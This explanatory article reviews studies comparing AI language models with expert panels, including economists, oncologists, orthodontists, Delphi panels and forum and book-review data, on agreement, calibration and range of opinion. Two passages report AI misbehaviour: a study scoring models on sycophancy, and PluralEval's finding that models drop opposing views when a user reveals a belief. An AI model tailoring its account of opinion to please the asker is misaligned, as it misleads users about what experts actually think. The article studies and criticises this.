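On the other hand, the economists had some advantages. Each economist's vote counted towards the modal answer, which slightly raised their match rate. They could also decline to answer, and did so 17.9% of the time, presumably when they knew least. The models had to answer every time, and their closest option to abstaining, "uncertain", counted as wrong whenever most of the panel had a definite view.

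A model can also have a low calibration error even if its confidence scores don't show which of its answers are doubtful. The models in the study varied their scores less than the economists did. The entropy of the economists' scores was 3.17 bits, near the maximum of 3.32 for a ten-point scale, while the models ranged from 1.07 to 2.50. More varied scores give an economist more chances to be far too confident or not nearly confident enough.

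Some of the matches may come from votes in the models' training data, since the Center publishes the votes online. Gürdal and Torul checked whether errors rose on propositions published after a model's training data ended. They found a rise of about 0.21 points on the five-point scale for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but none for Claude 3 Haiku. They tested only these two older models because too few propositions had been published after the newer models' training data ended.

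### Asking several models instead of several economists

The economics data suggest that disagreements among AI models don't resemble those among experts, so putting the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably doesn't work as a way to get a range of opinion. Gürdal and Torul compared all 105 pairs of models with 3,419 pairs of economists who had answered at least 100 of the same propositions. The table shows how often both members of a pair gave exactly the same answer.

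| | Pairs of models | Pairs of economists |
|---|---|---|
| All propositions | 69.4% | 39.1% |
| Least contested third | 79.6% | 46.5% |
| Most contested third | 61.0% | 31.2% |

On the most contested propositions, two economists give different answers about 69% of the time, but two models do so only 39% of the time. Choosing models from different companies barely increases disagreement. Models from the same company agreed 70.8% of the time, and models from different companies agreed 69.2% of the time.

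Some of this gap comes from how the models used the scale. They almost never chose "strongly agree", so they had fewer answers to differ on. If answers were drawn at random from the pooled shares in the first table, two models would agree 44% of the time and two economists with opinions 28% of the time. That 16-point difference is about half of the 30-point gap. The rest probably reflects more similar judgements, because the models' votes were also more strongly correlated (0.65 against 0.37), and correlation depends less on how often each answer is used.

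The models also agreed with each other more often than with the economists. On average, they matched one another 69.4% of the time and the economists' most common vote about 58% of the time. So in at least 11% of cases, a pair of models agreed on an answer other than the economists' most common one. Agreement between two models may therefore reflect a view that most of the panel doesn't share.

Other research has found that models make the same errors on questions with an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority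 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the effect of such overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With no correlation, nine models count as nine votes. With perfect correlation, they count as one. Kohli had nine models from seven families label texts from ChaosNLI, the collection with 100 human votes per text, and treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation on one set of texts was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Across three sets the result was 2.2 to 2.5, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels. On that first set, the nine models were wrong about 9% of the time even when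 they were unanimous.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many independent forecasters three chatbots are equivalent to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1.

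These effective votes measure how well a group finds the correct or majority answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) instead measures how well a group's answers reproduce the split in opinion, by comparing the pooled answers of 32 models with the human votes in ChaosNLI. The models came about as close to the human split as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. Li, Yu and Li estimate that adding more models of the same kind would raise this to 4.0 at most. The people in ChaosNLI were not experts and were labelling short texts, so the number for economists could be different. If it were similar, asking four economists would tell you more about the split than asking 32 models.

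However, models do not always agree more than people expect. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026), seven models scored 1,946 conference calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. The correlation between two models' rankings of the calls averaged only 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive the managers sounded and 0.32 for integrity. It was lowest, at 0.23, on a task with an explicit counting rule, where one would expect the models to agree most.

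The models' disagreement about a call didn't predict whether financial analysts would disagree in their later forecasts. It seems to have come mostly from differences between the models. Even two models that both stated high confidence agreed no more than usual. The seven models were cheaper versions from late 2025, and newer ones disagreed less, though still substantially. Whether three chatbots give the same answer therefore doesn't establish whether experts agree.

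A group of models may also lean towards some economists more than others. Gürdal and Torul compared economists on the same proposition and found that 13 of the 15 models were more likely to match Nobel Prize winners, by 0.7 to 3.0 percentage points. They also report a bias towards "freshwater" economists, a market-oriented school they identify with Chicago and the Hoover Institution. However, they measured this bias against economists who belong to neither the freshwater school nor its rival, the "saltwater" school of Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, and several models favoured both schools over that baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured freshwater economists by 3.8 points and saltwater ones by 1.9, while GPT-5.2 favoured the two schools about equally, by 1.8 and 1.9 points.

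Because each model answered only once, at a temperature of zero, the study can't show how much one model's answers would vary across repeated runs. A model might answer "agree" in six runs out of ten and "disagree" in the other four, but the data would contain only one "agree". The finding is about differences between models under one fixed prompt.

### Simulated forecasters and executives

Researchers can ask one model to play many people instead of asking many models. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 short descriptions of economists and other specialists and had it answer the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters in each role. They covered 50 rounds, and each prompt included recent economic data and the Bank's latest press release.

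The simulated forecasters were about as accurate as the real ones but hardly disagreed with each other. For inflation in the following year, the standard deviation of the real forecasts was typically 0.243 percentage points, while that of the simulated ones was 0.041, about a sixth as large. In at least half of the rounds, the middle half of the simulated forecasts for that year were identical. Removing the descriptions made no measurable difference to accuracy. A general description, such as a financial economist who studies business cycles, evidently had little effect on the model's forecast.

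Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks regularly ask chief financial officers to rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) took 6,075 of these answers, given between 2002 and 2025, and asked GPT-5.4 to answer as the same executive on the same date. The prompt described the company, included the executive's own past answers if there were any, and allowed a web search restricted to material from before that date. The researchers averaged three responses to each prompt.

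Within a quarter, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average 75% of that of the real answers (12.3 against 16.5 points). It was 90% for executives whose past answers were in the prompt, but 26% for first-time respondents.

The comparison has to be made within each quarter, because pooling all the years partly hides how little the model's answers differ at any one time. The pooled standard deviations are nearly equal, at 16.2 for the model and 17.6 for the executives. But they also include changes in the general mood over time, and the model's average moved more from quarter to quarter than the executives' did.

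Graham and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in the real answers the simulated ones could explain. They kept the same 3,594 answers and changed only the prompt, so differences between newcomers and regular respondents couldn't affect the result. Company details, web search or both explained about 10%, while the executives' past answers alone explained 31%. Adding company details to the past answers raised this to 36%, and the full prompt reached 38%. Gemma 4, a smaller Google model that ran without web search, gave similar results with the same past answers.

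Much of the realistic spread may come from the prompt. If it gives past scores of around 40 for one executive and around 80 for another, a model can reproduce their disagreement by staying close to those numbers. Graham and colleagues found that the model's answers helped predict each executive's new score even after they accounted for the last one, so the model was doing more than copying. But it still depended on real people's scores for its starting point.

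Graham and colleagues caution that simulations may be unreliable for companies with no survey history, and would probably get worse if the real executives stopped answering. Those are the cases where the method would be most useful. An ordinary question to a chatbot resembles the case of a company with no survey history, since it comes with no record of what particular experts have said before.

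## Comparison with panels of doctors

Every two years, specialists from around the world meet at the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference and vote on how to treat early breast cancer where trials are missing or conflict. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) compared the 2025 votes with answers from Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison used 81 multiple-choice questions, each with votes from 61 to 69 experts. Each model answered each question once, with a prompt to answer as an expert physician using literature published before March 2025. The vote counts first appeared in print after the test, so the models couldn't have looked them up.

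To measure how far the experts agreed on a question, the researchers calculated

consensus strength = 100 × (P_max − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P_max is the share of experts who chose the modal answer and k is the number of options. The result is 0 if the votes are spread evenly over the options and 100 if they are unanimous. The twenty invented woodworkers, half of whom chose the same one of three angles, have a consensus strength of 25. To reach 50, the favourite angle would need two-thirds of the votes.

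On average, the models chose the panel's most common answer 58.6% of the time, compared with 29.8% expected from random picks. A match means more when there are more options. On the 15 questions with two options, the models matched the panel 65.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random picks, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. On questions with five or more options, they matched 42.6% of the time, more than double the 18.8% expected from random picks.

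The models matched the panel more often when the experts agreed more, much as they did with the economists. Each extra point of consensus strength multiplied the odds of a match (the chance of a match divided by the chance of a mismatch) by 1.04. A difference of 25 points multiplies the odds by 1.04²⁵, or about 2.7, which raises a 50% chance of a match to about 73%. Given the statistical uncertainty in the 1.04, that figure could be from 62% to 81%.

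### How a typical expert would score

The data don't show that disagreement among the experts affected the models more than it would affect an individual expert. With three options, a randomly chosen panel member has a 50% chance of matching the panel's most common answer at a consensus strength of 25 and a 67% chance at 50, so the odds double. The models' odds rose by a factor of 2.7, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 4.3, which includes a doubling. Oseledchyk and colleagues conclude that the models mainly amplify the prevailing evidence and that their answers scatter when the evidence is contested, but the experts' own votes follow much the same pattern.

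The models' overall match rate should also be compared with that of an individual expert, and in one study the two were about the same. Pan, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, put 139 questions from the same conference to three older models. They ran each question five times and compared each model's most frequent answer with the panel's. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Pro matched the panel on 63.3% of questions and GPT-4o on 60.4%. The experts matched it 62.0% of the time on average, based on the share of votes that the panel's most frequent answer received.

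The models and experts also had similar match rates on the divided questions. On the 25 questions where at least 80% of the experts agreed, the models matched 84 to 88% of the time. On the other 114, they matched 54 to 59% of the time, and the published averages imply that a typical expert's rate was between 54 and 58%.

Pan and colleagues consider the models' match rate far too low for clinical use, but an average member of the panel would also fail by that standard. This doesn't mean the models are as good as the experts, because two advisers can disagree with the majority equally often for very different reasons.

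### Why the models departed from the majority

On 40 of the 81 questions in the newer study, at most two of the four models matched the panel. Oseledchyk, a breast cancer specialist, reviewed the models' reasons for these 40. He found knowledge gaps or misread evidence in 18 cases, defensible alternatives in 14, and points the panel had given too little weight in 8 cases.

Some gaps were serious. In one case, the models inferred that an immunotherapy would work after surgery because it had worked before surgery, although trials of its use after surgery had failed. Nine of the 18 questions with gaps were about using CDK4/6 inhibitors, which slow cell division, after surgery. On seven questions, none of the models cited NATALEE, an important trial of one of these drugs. One model had used the trial correctly on other questions, so the evidence was available to it.

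In two of the eight favourable cases, both about a slow-growing type of tumour, the models recommended hormone treatment before surgery instead of the chemotherapy the panel favoured. In another, they recommended leaving out radiotherapy to the armpit when only a few isolated tumour cells remained, which agrees with a leading American guideline.

By this count, the models had a reasonable case on 22 of the 40 questions where most models missed the modal answer or the models split evenly. But a single reviewer classified the questions, knowing how both the panel and the models had answered. A reviewer who trusted the panel more might have put some of the 22 in the first group.

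The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence but didn't analyse the replies in the article. They therefore left out the most important test of calibration, which is whether the models were less confident when the panel was divided or when their own knowledge had gaps. All four models chose the same option on only 29 of the 81 questions. Each model answered only once, so some of the differences between them might disappear or reverse in another run.

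### Newer chatbots and a panel of three

*Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 Thinking in ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers wrote 40 fictional cases in which a patient asks, in Turkish, whether to get clear aligners or fixed braces. For each case, three orthodontists chose one of five answers: aligners, braces, either, an examination first, or a specialist assessment. They were unanimous on 17 cases and split two to one on the other 23.

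The table shows how often each chatbot matched the majority, and how that changed when the researchers replaced the majority's answer with the dissenter's on the 23 split cases. The last row is calculated from the orthodontists' votes.

| | Matched the majority | Matched when the dissenter's answer counted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Claude | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 42.5% | 52.5% |
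| Gemini | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Average orthodontist | 80.8% | 61.7% |

ChatGPT's lead over Gemini shrank from 45 points to 15, and the differences between the four chatbots were no longer statistically significant. One vote per case had decided much of the ranking, but not all of it, because the chatbots still differed significantly on the 17 unanimous cases.

ChatGPT agreed with the majority of the three-person panel about as often as the average orthodontist on it did. The orthodontists had a considerable advantage, because each one's own vote helped determine the majority. However, the chatbots answered each case only once, on a single afternoon, and the orthodontists judged written descriptions without examining any patients.

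A mismatch could also be harmless. If the orthodontists thought either treatment would work and a chatbot recommended an examination first, the answer counted as a miss, although that advice would serve many patients well.

### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have their own method for scoring judgement when experts disagree. A script concordance test describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new finding. The student rates how much the finding changes the case for that diagnosis or treatment, usually from −2 (much weaker) to +2 (much stronger). A panel of doctors has already answered the same questions, and the student's credit depends on their votes:

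credit = (panel members who chose the student's rating) / (panel members who chose the modal rating)

In an invented example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung and then learns that the patient has just taken a long flight. Of twenty panel members, twelve rate the effect +1, six rate it 0 and two rate it +2. A student gets full credit for answering +1, 6/12 (0.5) for 0, 2/12 (about 0.17) for +2 and nothing for any other rating.

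Partial credit gives minority answers some score, whereas a simple match with the modal answer gives them none. But the best strategy is still to guess the modal answer every time, which scores 100%. A randomly chosen panel member in the example would score about 77% on average. So someone can score highly by either method without knowing that eight of the twenty doctors chose something else.

In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, Liam McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets. They compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). The version published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025 tested ten models. The table combines scores from the preprint and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the journal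 article.

| Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8% | Journal |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | Journal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | Preprint |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2% | Journal |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% | Journal |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% | Preprint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% | Journal |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Training a model to reason step by step didn't reliably help. The reasoning model o3 scored highest of the models, but two other reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, scored below GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

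McCoy and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models, especially those trained to reason, chose the ends of the scale too often, and they often failed to recognise that a finding should change nothing. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. That is a poor result, but random answers would make the same mistake 80% of the time, because four of the five points on the scale mean the detail is relevant.

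Overconfidence has a slightly different meaning here than in the usual tests of calibration, which compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The researchers compared the models' ratings with doctors' ratings. A rating of +2 means that a finding strongly supports a diagnosis, and a model could give that rating while being unsure of it. Still, a model that reacts too strongly to each new detail could easily become too sure of a diagnosis.

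### Does the scoring favour cautious answers?

One published criticism of script concordance tests is that students may be able to raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, cite earlier research in which weak students did this. They tried to prevent it by including more questions on which the experts favoured an extreme rating. Even so, their 75 experts chose −2 or +2 in 390 of 2,250 answers (about 17%), so a student who never used those ratings would have avoided the least popular part of the scale.

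This criticism makes the models' scores harder to interpret. A model that tends to choose extreme ratings loses marks even when it correctly judges which way a finding points. In the blood-clot example, +2 earns 0.17 while 0 earns 0.5, although a doctor who thinks the flight matters might consider +2 the more sensible mistake. A developer could probably raise a model's score just by training it to choose milder ratings. But the lost marks also reflect a real fault if users take the strength of a rating seriously.

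The choice of panel also affects the score. Peyrony and colleagues marked the same 935 students' answers against different groups of doctors. The students' median score was 69.1 with a panel of twenty residents and 65.4 with a panel of twenty experienced physicians. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between o3 and GPT-4o. The gap between the models is still meaningful because both were scored against the same panels, but the 67.8% score can only be interpreted in relation to those panels.

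Models have done better on other tests of clinical reasoning. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) describes a study in Science in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians. Part of that test used 143 published cases with a known diagnosis, so the model's answers could be checked. A model could do very well on such cases and still misjudge how much weight doctors would give to an ambiguous finding.

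In a 2026 test of 21 models, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found a similar contrast within the same cases. Medical Economics reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider. This result is more relevant to coverage, though the test compared the models with a standard for each case, not with a panel's votes.

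### Consensus among repeated runs

The older St. Gallen study ran each question five times. Agreement among repeated answers is a common signal of confidence, so these runs can partly make up for the missing confidence analysis. The table compares DeepSeek-V3's consistency (the average share of runs that gave its most frequent answer) with how often that answer matched the panel.

| | Questions | Model's consistency | Matched the modal vote | Experts choosing the modal answer |
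|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 139 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Genetic testing | 17 | 87.1% | 76.5% | 67.7% |
| Radiation therapy | 28 | 85.0% | 53.6% | 64.0% |
| Drugs for the most common type of breast cancer | 44 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 58.3% |

The model was almost equally consistent on all three topics, but its match rate ranged from 50% to 76%. If its consistency is treated as a measure of confidence, the model was overconfident by 11 percentage points on genetic testing and 34 on the drugs.

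The model's answers were also less varied than the experts' votes. Part of the difference comes from the small number of runs, since small samples are often lopsided by chance. If five experts were drawn from a panel split 60–40, their most common answer would have about 70% of the votes on average, still well below the model's 86.7%. The prompts may also have narrowed the answers, since Pan and colleagues gave the models the same two treatment guidelines and told them to answer from those.

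A replication of a Delphi study found even less variety. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, then reconsider their answers after seeing the group's, often over several rounds. The original study asked 24 experts how AI would change pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue and other samples, by 2030. They rated 180 statements and questions from 1 to 7. Consensus on an item meant that the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than one point.

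Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 in 2024 for their paper *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (2026). They ran each model five times at each of three temperatures and treated each set of five ratings as a panel. The table shows the share of questions that reached consensus.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
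|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.3% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 89.4% | 90.0% |

The human experts reached consensus on 78.3% of the questions, a smaller share than any model did at any temperature. The figures for GPT-3.5 understate its consistency because the researchers couldn't calculate a result for questions with too many missing ratings. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 reached consensus on every question that had a result.

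Pantanowitz and colleagues treat this as a proof of concept. They suggest that models might replace expert panels in some Delphi studies after much more validation, but they expect others to still need human panels. They also warn that the high consensus reflects a model's internal consistency and isn't evidence that its answers are more valid.

That warning supports a less optimistic reading, that the study mostly measured narrowing. Five runs of one model are more like one person answering five times than like five experts. At temperature 0, consensus is almost guaranteed on any question. If a model's consensus reflected the state of expert opinion, it should be rarer where the experts disagreed. But at temperature 1, GPT-4o reached consensus on 93% of the questions where the experts had agreed and 95% of those where they hadn't.

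The researchers also report that raising the temperature brought the models closer to the experts, because fewer of the differences between them were statistically significant. But differences are harder to detect when ratings are more scattered, especially with only five ratings. GPT-4o's median rating equalled the experts' on 46.1% of questions at temperature 0 and 46.7% at 0.7, so its typical answer hardly improved. The experts' results were published before the models answered, and some may have been in the training data.

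### Telling accepted items from contested ones

Even if a model can't reproduce the votes, it might still recognise that some propositions have more support than others. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Delphi study in which 77 spine surgeons had considered which details researchers should always report in studies of keyhole surgery for disc disease. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 166 of these details on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

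All three models ranked the details in roughly the same order as the surgeons did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 for Gemini, 0.62 for Claude and 0.57 for GPT-5.2. But between 81 and 96% of the models' answers were "agree" or "strongly agree", and all three models supported 31 details that fewer than half the surgeons did, including the forceps used (30% of surgeons) and regulatory approval (35%). Only one detail had the support of at least 85% of the surgeons but not of all three models.

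The researchers then checked whether the models' ratings could sort the details into three groups: 82 with strong agreement among the surgeons, 16 with moderate agreement and 68 without consensus. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predictions of strong agreement, the neutral answer as moderate agreement, and the two negative answers as no consensus. The models put 51 to 52% of the details in the right group. A model that always answered "agree" would have got 49% right.

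Gemini and Claude gave the highest rating to all 14 surgical complications on the list, including some that fewer than half the surgeons had endorsed. By contrast, the models in the economics study almost never chose "strongly agree", so not all language models avoid the top of a scale.

Some of the bias came from the answer format. For 40 of the details, the researchers asked the models for a single digit and told them not to decline. GPT-5.2's share of favourable answers fell from 95% to 65% and Gemini's from 85% to 70%, while Claude's barely changed, from 75% to 72.5%. The ranking of the details stayed similar.

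The study also asked the models for their own view rather than a prediction of what surgeons would say. Wanting researchers to report nearly everything is a coherent position, especially for a model, which doesn't have to do the reporting. But it would be a mistake to read a model's "agree" as a sign that experts agree.

Asking models directly for the level of agreement may not work either. İyigün and colleagues asked the models what percentage of the surgeons had endorsed particular details, to find out whether they had seen the original study. GPT-5.2 gave the correct figure of 92% for one detail, but it also gave 92% for a detail the researchers made up. Claude declined to give any percentages.

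## Everyday advice, craft and taste

There are published records of how economists and breast cancer specialists vote on fixed propositions. Few crafts have such records, so the evidence on everyday advice comes mostly from online forums, book reviews and creativity tests. This is weaker evidence about expertise but closer to what people ask chatbots about.

### Why good craft advice differs

The best advice often depends on how much the learner already knows. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews experiments in which teaching methods that worked well for beginners stopped helping more experienced learners, and sometimes held them back. The paper attributes this to the limits of working memory. A worked example or written procedure saves beginners from having to keep every step in mind at once, but experienced learners already know the steps, so it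 only gives them more to read. In a 2001 experiment by some of the same researchers, trade apprentices at first learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, but problem solving became the better method as they gained experience.

These experiments measured learning from instruction, so applying them to a single piece of advice is an inference. But if one good teacher recommends a honing guide (a jig that holds the blade at a fixed angle) and another recommends sharpening freehand, each may be right about the students they usually teach.

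Practitioners also give different answers because they want different results. A baker who likes chewy biscuits and one who likes crisp ones will recommend different baking times for the same dough, and neither is mistaken.

Much skill is also hard to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A cook who judges a sauce by its look and sound may say "ten minutes" when asked how long it takes, because the asker expects a number. Two cooks who would take the pan off the heat at the same moment can therefore give different answers. This limits what we can learn by comparing a model's answers with a panel's. The panel's answers record what practitioners say, and language models learn mostly from text, so the two could match even if neither describes what practitioners do.

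### Judges who disagree with themselves

Some of the spread in human judgments comes from individual judges being inconsistent. Robert Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted 30 wines without being told that three of the samples came from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

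The same wine can taste different after a sweet one or late in a long session, so carelessness doesn't explain every change. But whatever the cause, the effect is the same for someone deciding which bottle to buy.

A survey can measure inconsistency by asking everyone twice. If a is the chance that two different people give the same answer, and r is the chance that one person gives the same answer both times, then

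share of disagreement due to inconsistency = (1 − r) / (1 − a)

For the twenty woodworkers' chisel votes, a is 0.38. If each woodworker repeated their answer 80% of the time (r = 0.8), inconsistency would account for 0.2 / 0.62, or about a third, of the disagreement. If r were also 0.38, woodworkers would agree with themselves no more often than with each other, and inconsistency would account for all of the disagreement. The formula assumes that people don't remember their earlier answer. Hodgson's judges couldn't repeat a remembered score because they didn't know which glasses held the same wine.

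A model that exactly reproduces a panel's votes also reproduces the panel's inconsistency. Narrowing the range of answers may be harmless, or even useful, if it removes only that inconsistency. But a model that always recommends 25 degrees also leaves out the answers of woodworkers who have good reasons for 30 or 35 and would say the same next month.

### When raters prefer the model's advice

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) report a result in the models' favour on the quality of everyday advice. They collected the top 1,000 posts asking for advice between April 2022 and April 2024 on r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum on self-discipline with over two million members. After screening out distressing and unusable posts, they drew 50 at random from the remaining 300 and paired each with four replies: the highest-voted comment, a comment at the 90th percentile of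 votes, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time.

The raters were people who give advice at work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. The paper calls them experts but concedes that they may not technically be. They each read two posts and scored the four unlabelled replies from 1 to 7 on six statements about qualities such as clarity, respect and how well the reply suited the person. They then ranked the replies by overall effectiveness and by likely long-term benefit.

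GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ranked above the highest-voted human comment, and their lead grew when raters considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy (pleasing people instead of guiding them), where GPT-5 did slightly better. Raters recognised the models' replies as AI-written more readily than the human ones, but still preferred them.

In a second study, a language model looked for gaps in a reply and revised it. Revised human comments did best on overall effectiveness, while revised GPT-4o replies did best on long-term benefit. Part of the models' original lead may therefore have come from completeness and polish, though filling gaps can also improve the substance. The two studies had 210 participants in total.

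Neither ranking measures the range of a model's advice. Suppose fifty people ask how to stop procrastinating, and a model tells all of them to start with a five-minute task. If that is decent advice for most of them, the model could win most of the rankings, even if forum members would have suggested dozens of approaches. The study has only one reply per model for each post, so it can't show how much a model's advice would vary if the same person asked again. It also includes only two popular comments from each thread, which leaves out most of the range of the forum's advice.

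The raters judged advice for somebody else and never saw whether it worked. They also didn't have to say whether the lower-ranked replies were wrong. A rater could rank a reply last and still think it sound, so a test of calibration can't count the top-ranked reply as a right answer.

### Comparing models with many human answers

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces PluralEval, which tests how much of the range of opinion in forum threads a model covers. It uses about 1,200 Reddit threads from three forums, covering economics, politics, and people asking whether they behaved badly. The method splits comments into single opinions, groups those that make the same point, and checks which groups a model's response includes. The researchers ask the model for a set number of opinions, such as ten, in one response.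 That should make coverage easier than with an ordinary question, because the prompt explicitly requests variety.

Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because answers left out more of the opposing views. The user's belief also affected the model's judgement of which views were popular. In a check on the forum about behaviour, GPT-4.1 picked the higher-voted of two opinions 77.4% of the time when the prompt was neutral and 71.2% when it included a belief, both well above the 50% expected from guessing. Experts' votes don't change with the asker's opinion, so a calibrated model should report about the same split to a woodworker who mentions that he has always used 35 degrees as to anyone else.

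PluralEval uses a language model to match opinions. Mundada and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that this matcher agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test pairs. Most of its errors counted a related but different opinion as a match, so the coverage scores are probably somewhat too high. A reviewer objected that nobody had shown that people see higher-scoring responses as more varied.

Book reviews allow a comparison of models and people on a matter of taste. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* used 1,500 Goodreads reviews for each of 100 books, all written by 2017, before chatbots could have produced any. The researchers sorted the sentences in 1,000 reviews per book by topic, then sorted whole reviews into five groups, which they call perspectives, by their mix of topics. The other 500 reviews per book served as a human comparison for five models, including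 GPT-4.1 mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5.

When simply asked for a review, the models covered 41 to 73% of the sentence topics but only 28.5 to 43.4% of the perspectives, while the held-out human reviews covered 97.6% of the perspectives. When told to write as if it were many different people, Gemini covered 97.9% of the topics but only 33.8% of the perspectives. It mentioned nearly everything that readers mention, but usually combined the topics in fewer ways.

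Sample size may explain some of the gap, because the researchers generated only 100 reviews per book from each model with each type of prompt. A perspective found in 1% of reviews would be missing from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time, but from a sample of 500 less than 1% of the time. However, there is also a gap in entropy, which is less sensitive to rare perspectives. On a scale where 1 means all perspectives are equally common, people scored 0.50 and the models 0.15 to 0.25.

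The models' star ratings also varied less than people's. On a subset of ten books, people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.30 stars, while the models' standard deviations ranged from 0.35 to 0.86 with the plain request. Three of the five models gave higher ratings on average than people did.

The researchers argue that training data can't be the whole explanation, since a web crawl used to train two of the models contains an estimated 150,000 Goodreads reviews. But for the 77 of the 100 books that appeared in the crawl, there were only 612 single-review pages, or about eight per book, though summary pages may have added more reviews. A model could easily have seen too few reviews of a particular book to learn how readers divided over it.

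Yang and colleagues compare individual responses without first sorting them into opinions or topics. The table shows their three tasks alongside the book reviews. The model figures for their tasks are averages across five models at two temperatures, while those for the book reviews are ranges across models given the plain request.

| | Unit compared | Human answers collected | Models' coverage | Held-out people's coverage |
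|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | One use | 4,000 | 35.2% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | A list of ten words | 1,000 | 38.6% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | A passage of 200–250 words | 4,435 | 46.7% | 88.5% |
| Book reviews | A review's mix of topics | 1,500 for each of 100 books | 28.5–43.4% | 97.6% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because each study uses a different rule for when an answer counts as covered. Yang and colleagues count a human response as covered if a model's response lies within a certain distance of it, measured by an embedding model. The models covered about a fifth as many rope uses as the second human sample did at a stricter distance, and about three-fifths as many at a looser one. They covered fewer uses than people did at every distance tested, so the existence of the gap is more certain than its size.

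Being "covered" is also a weaker sign of similarity for stories than for uses of a rope, so a model could count as having covered a story while telling a different one. Two people and two language models checked 600 pairs of neighbouring answers. They judged the uses clearly similar in 77% of the covered rope pairs, but the events clearly similar in only 32% of the covered fan fiction pairs.

Models disproportionately missed unusual answers. People in the second sample also missed more of the answers far from the centre, but the gap between people and models was wider there. Well-known characters, places and dialogue were more common in the human passages that one model's fan fiction covered, while sentence fragments and characters from outside the series were more common in those it missed. Some of this difference arises because the human passages were excerpts written for a fan site, whereas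 the models wrote complete short stories.

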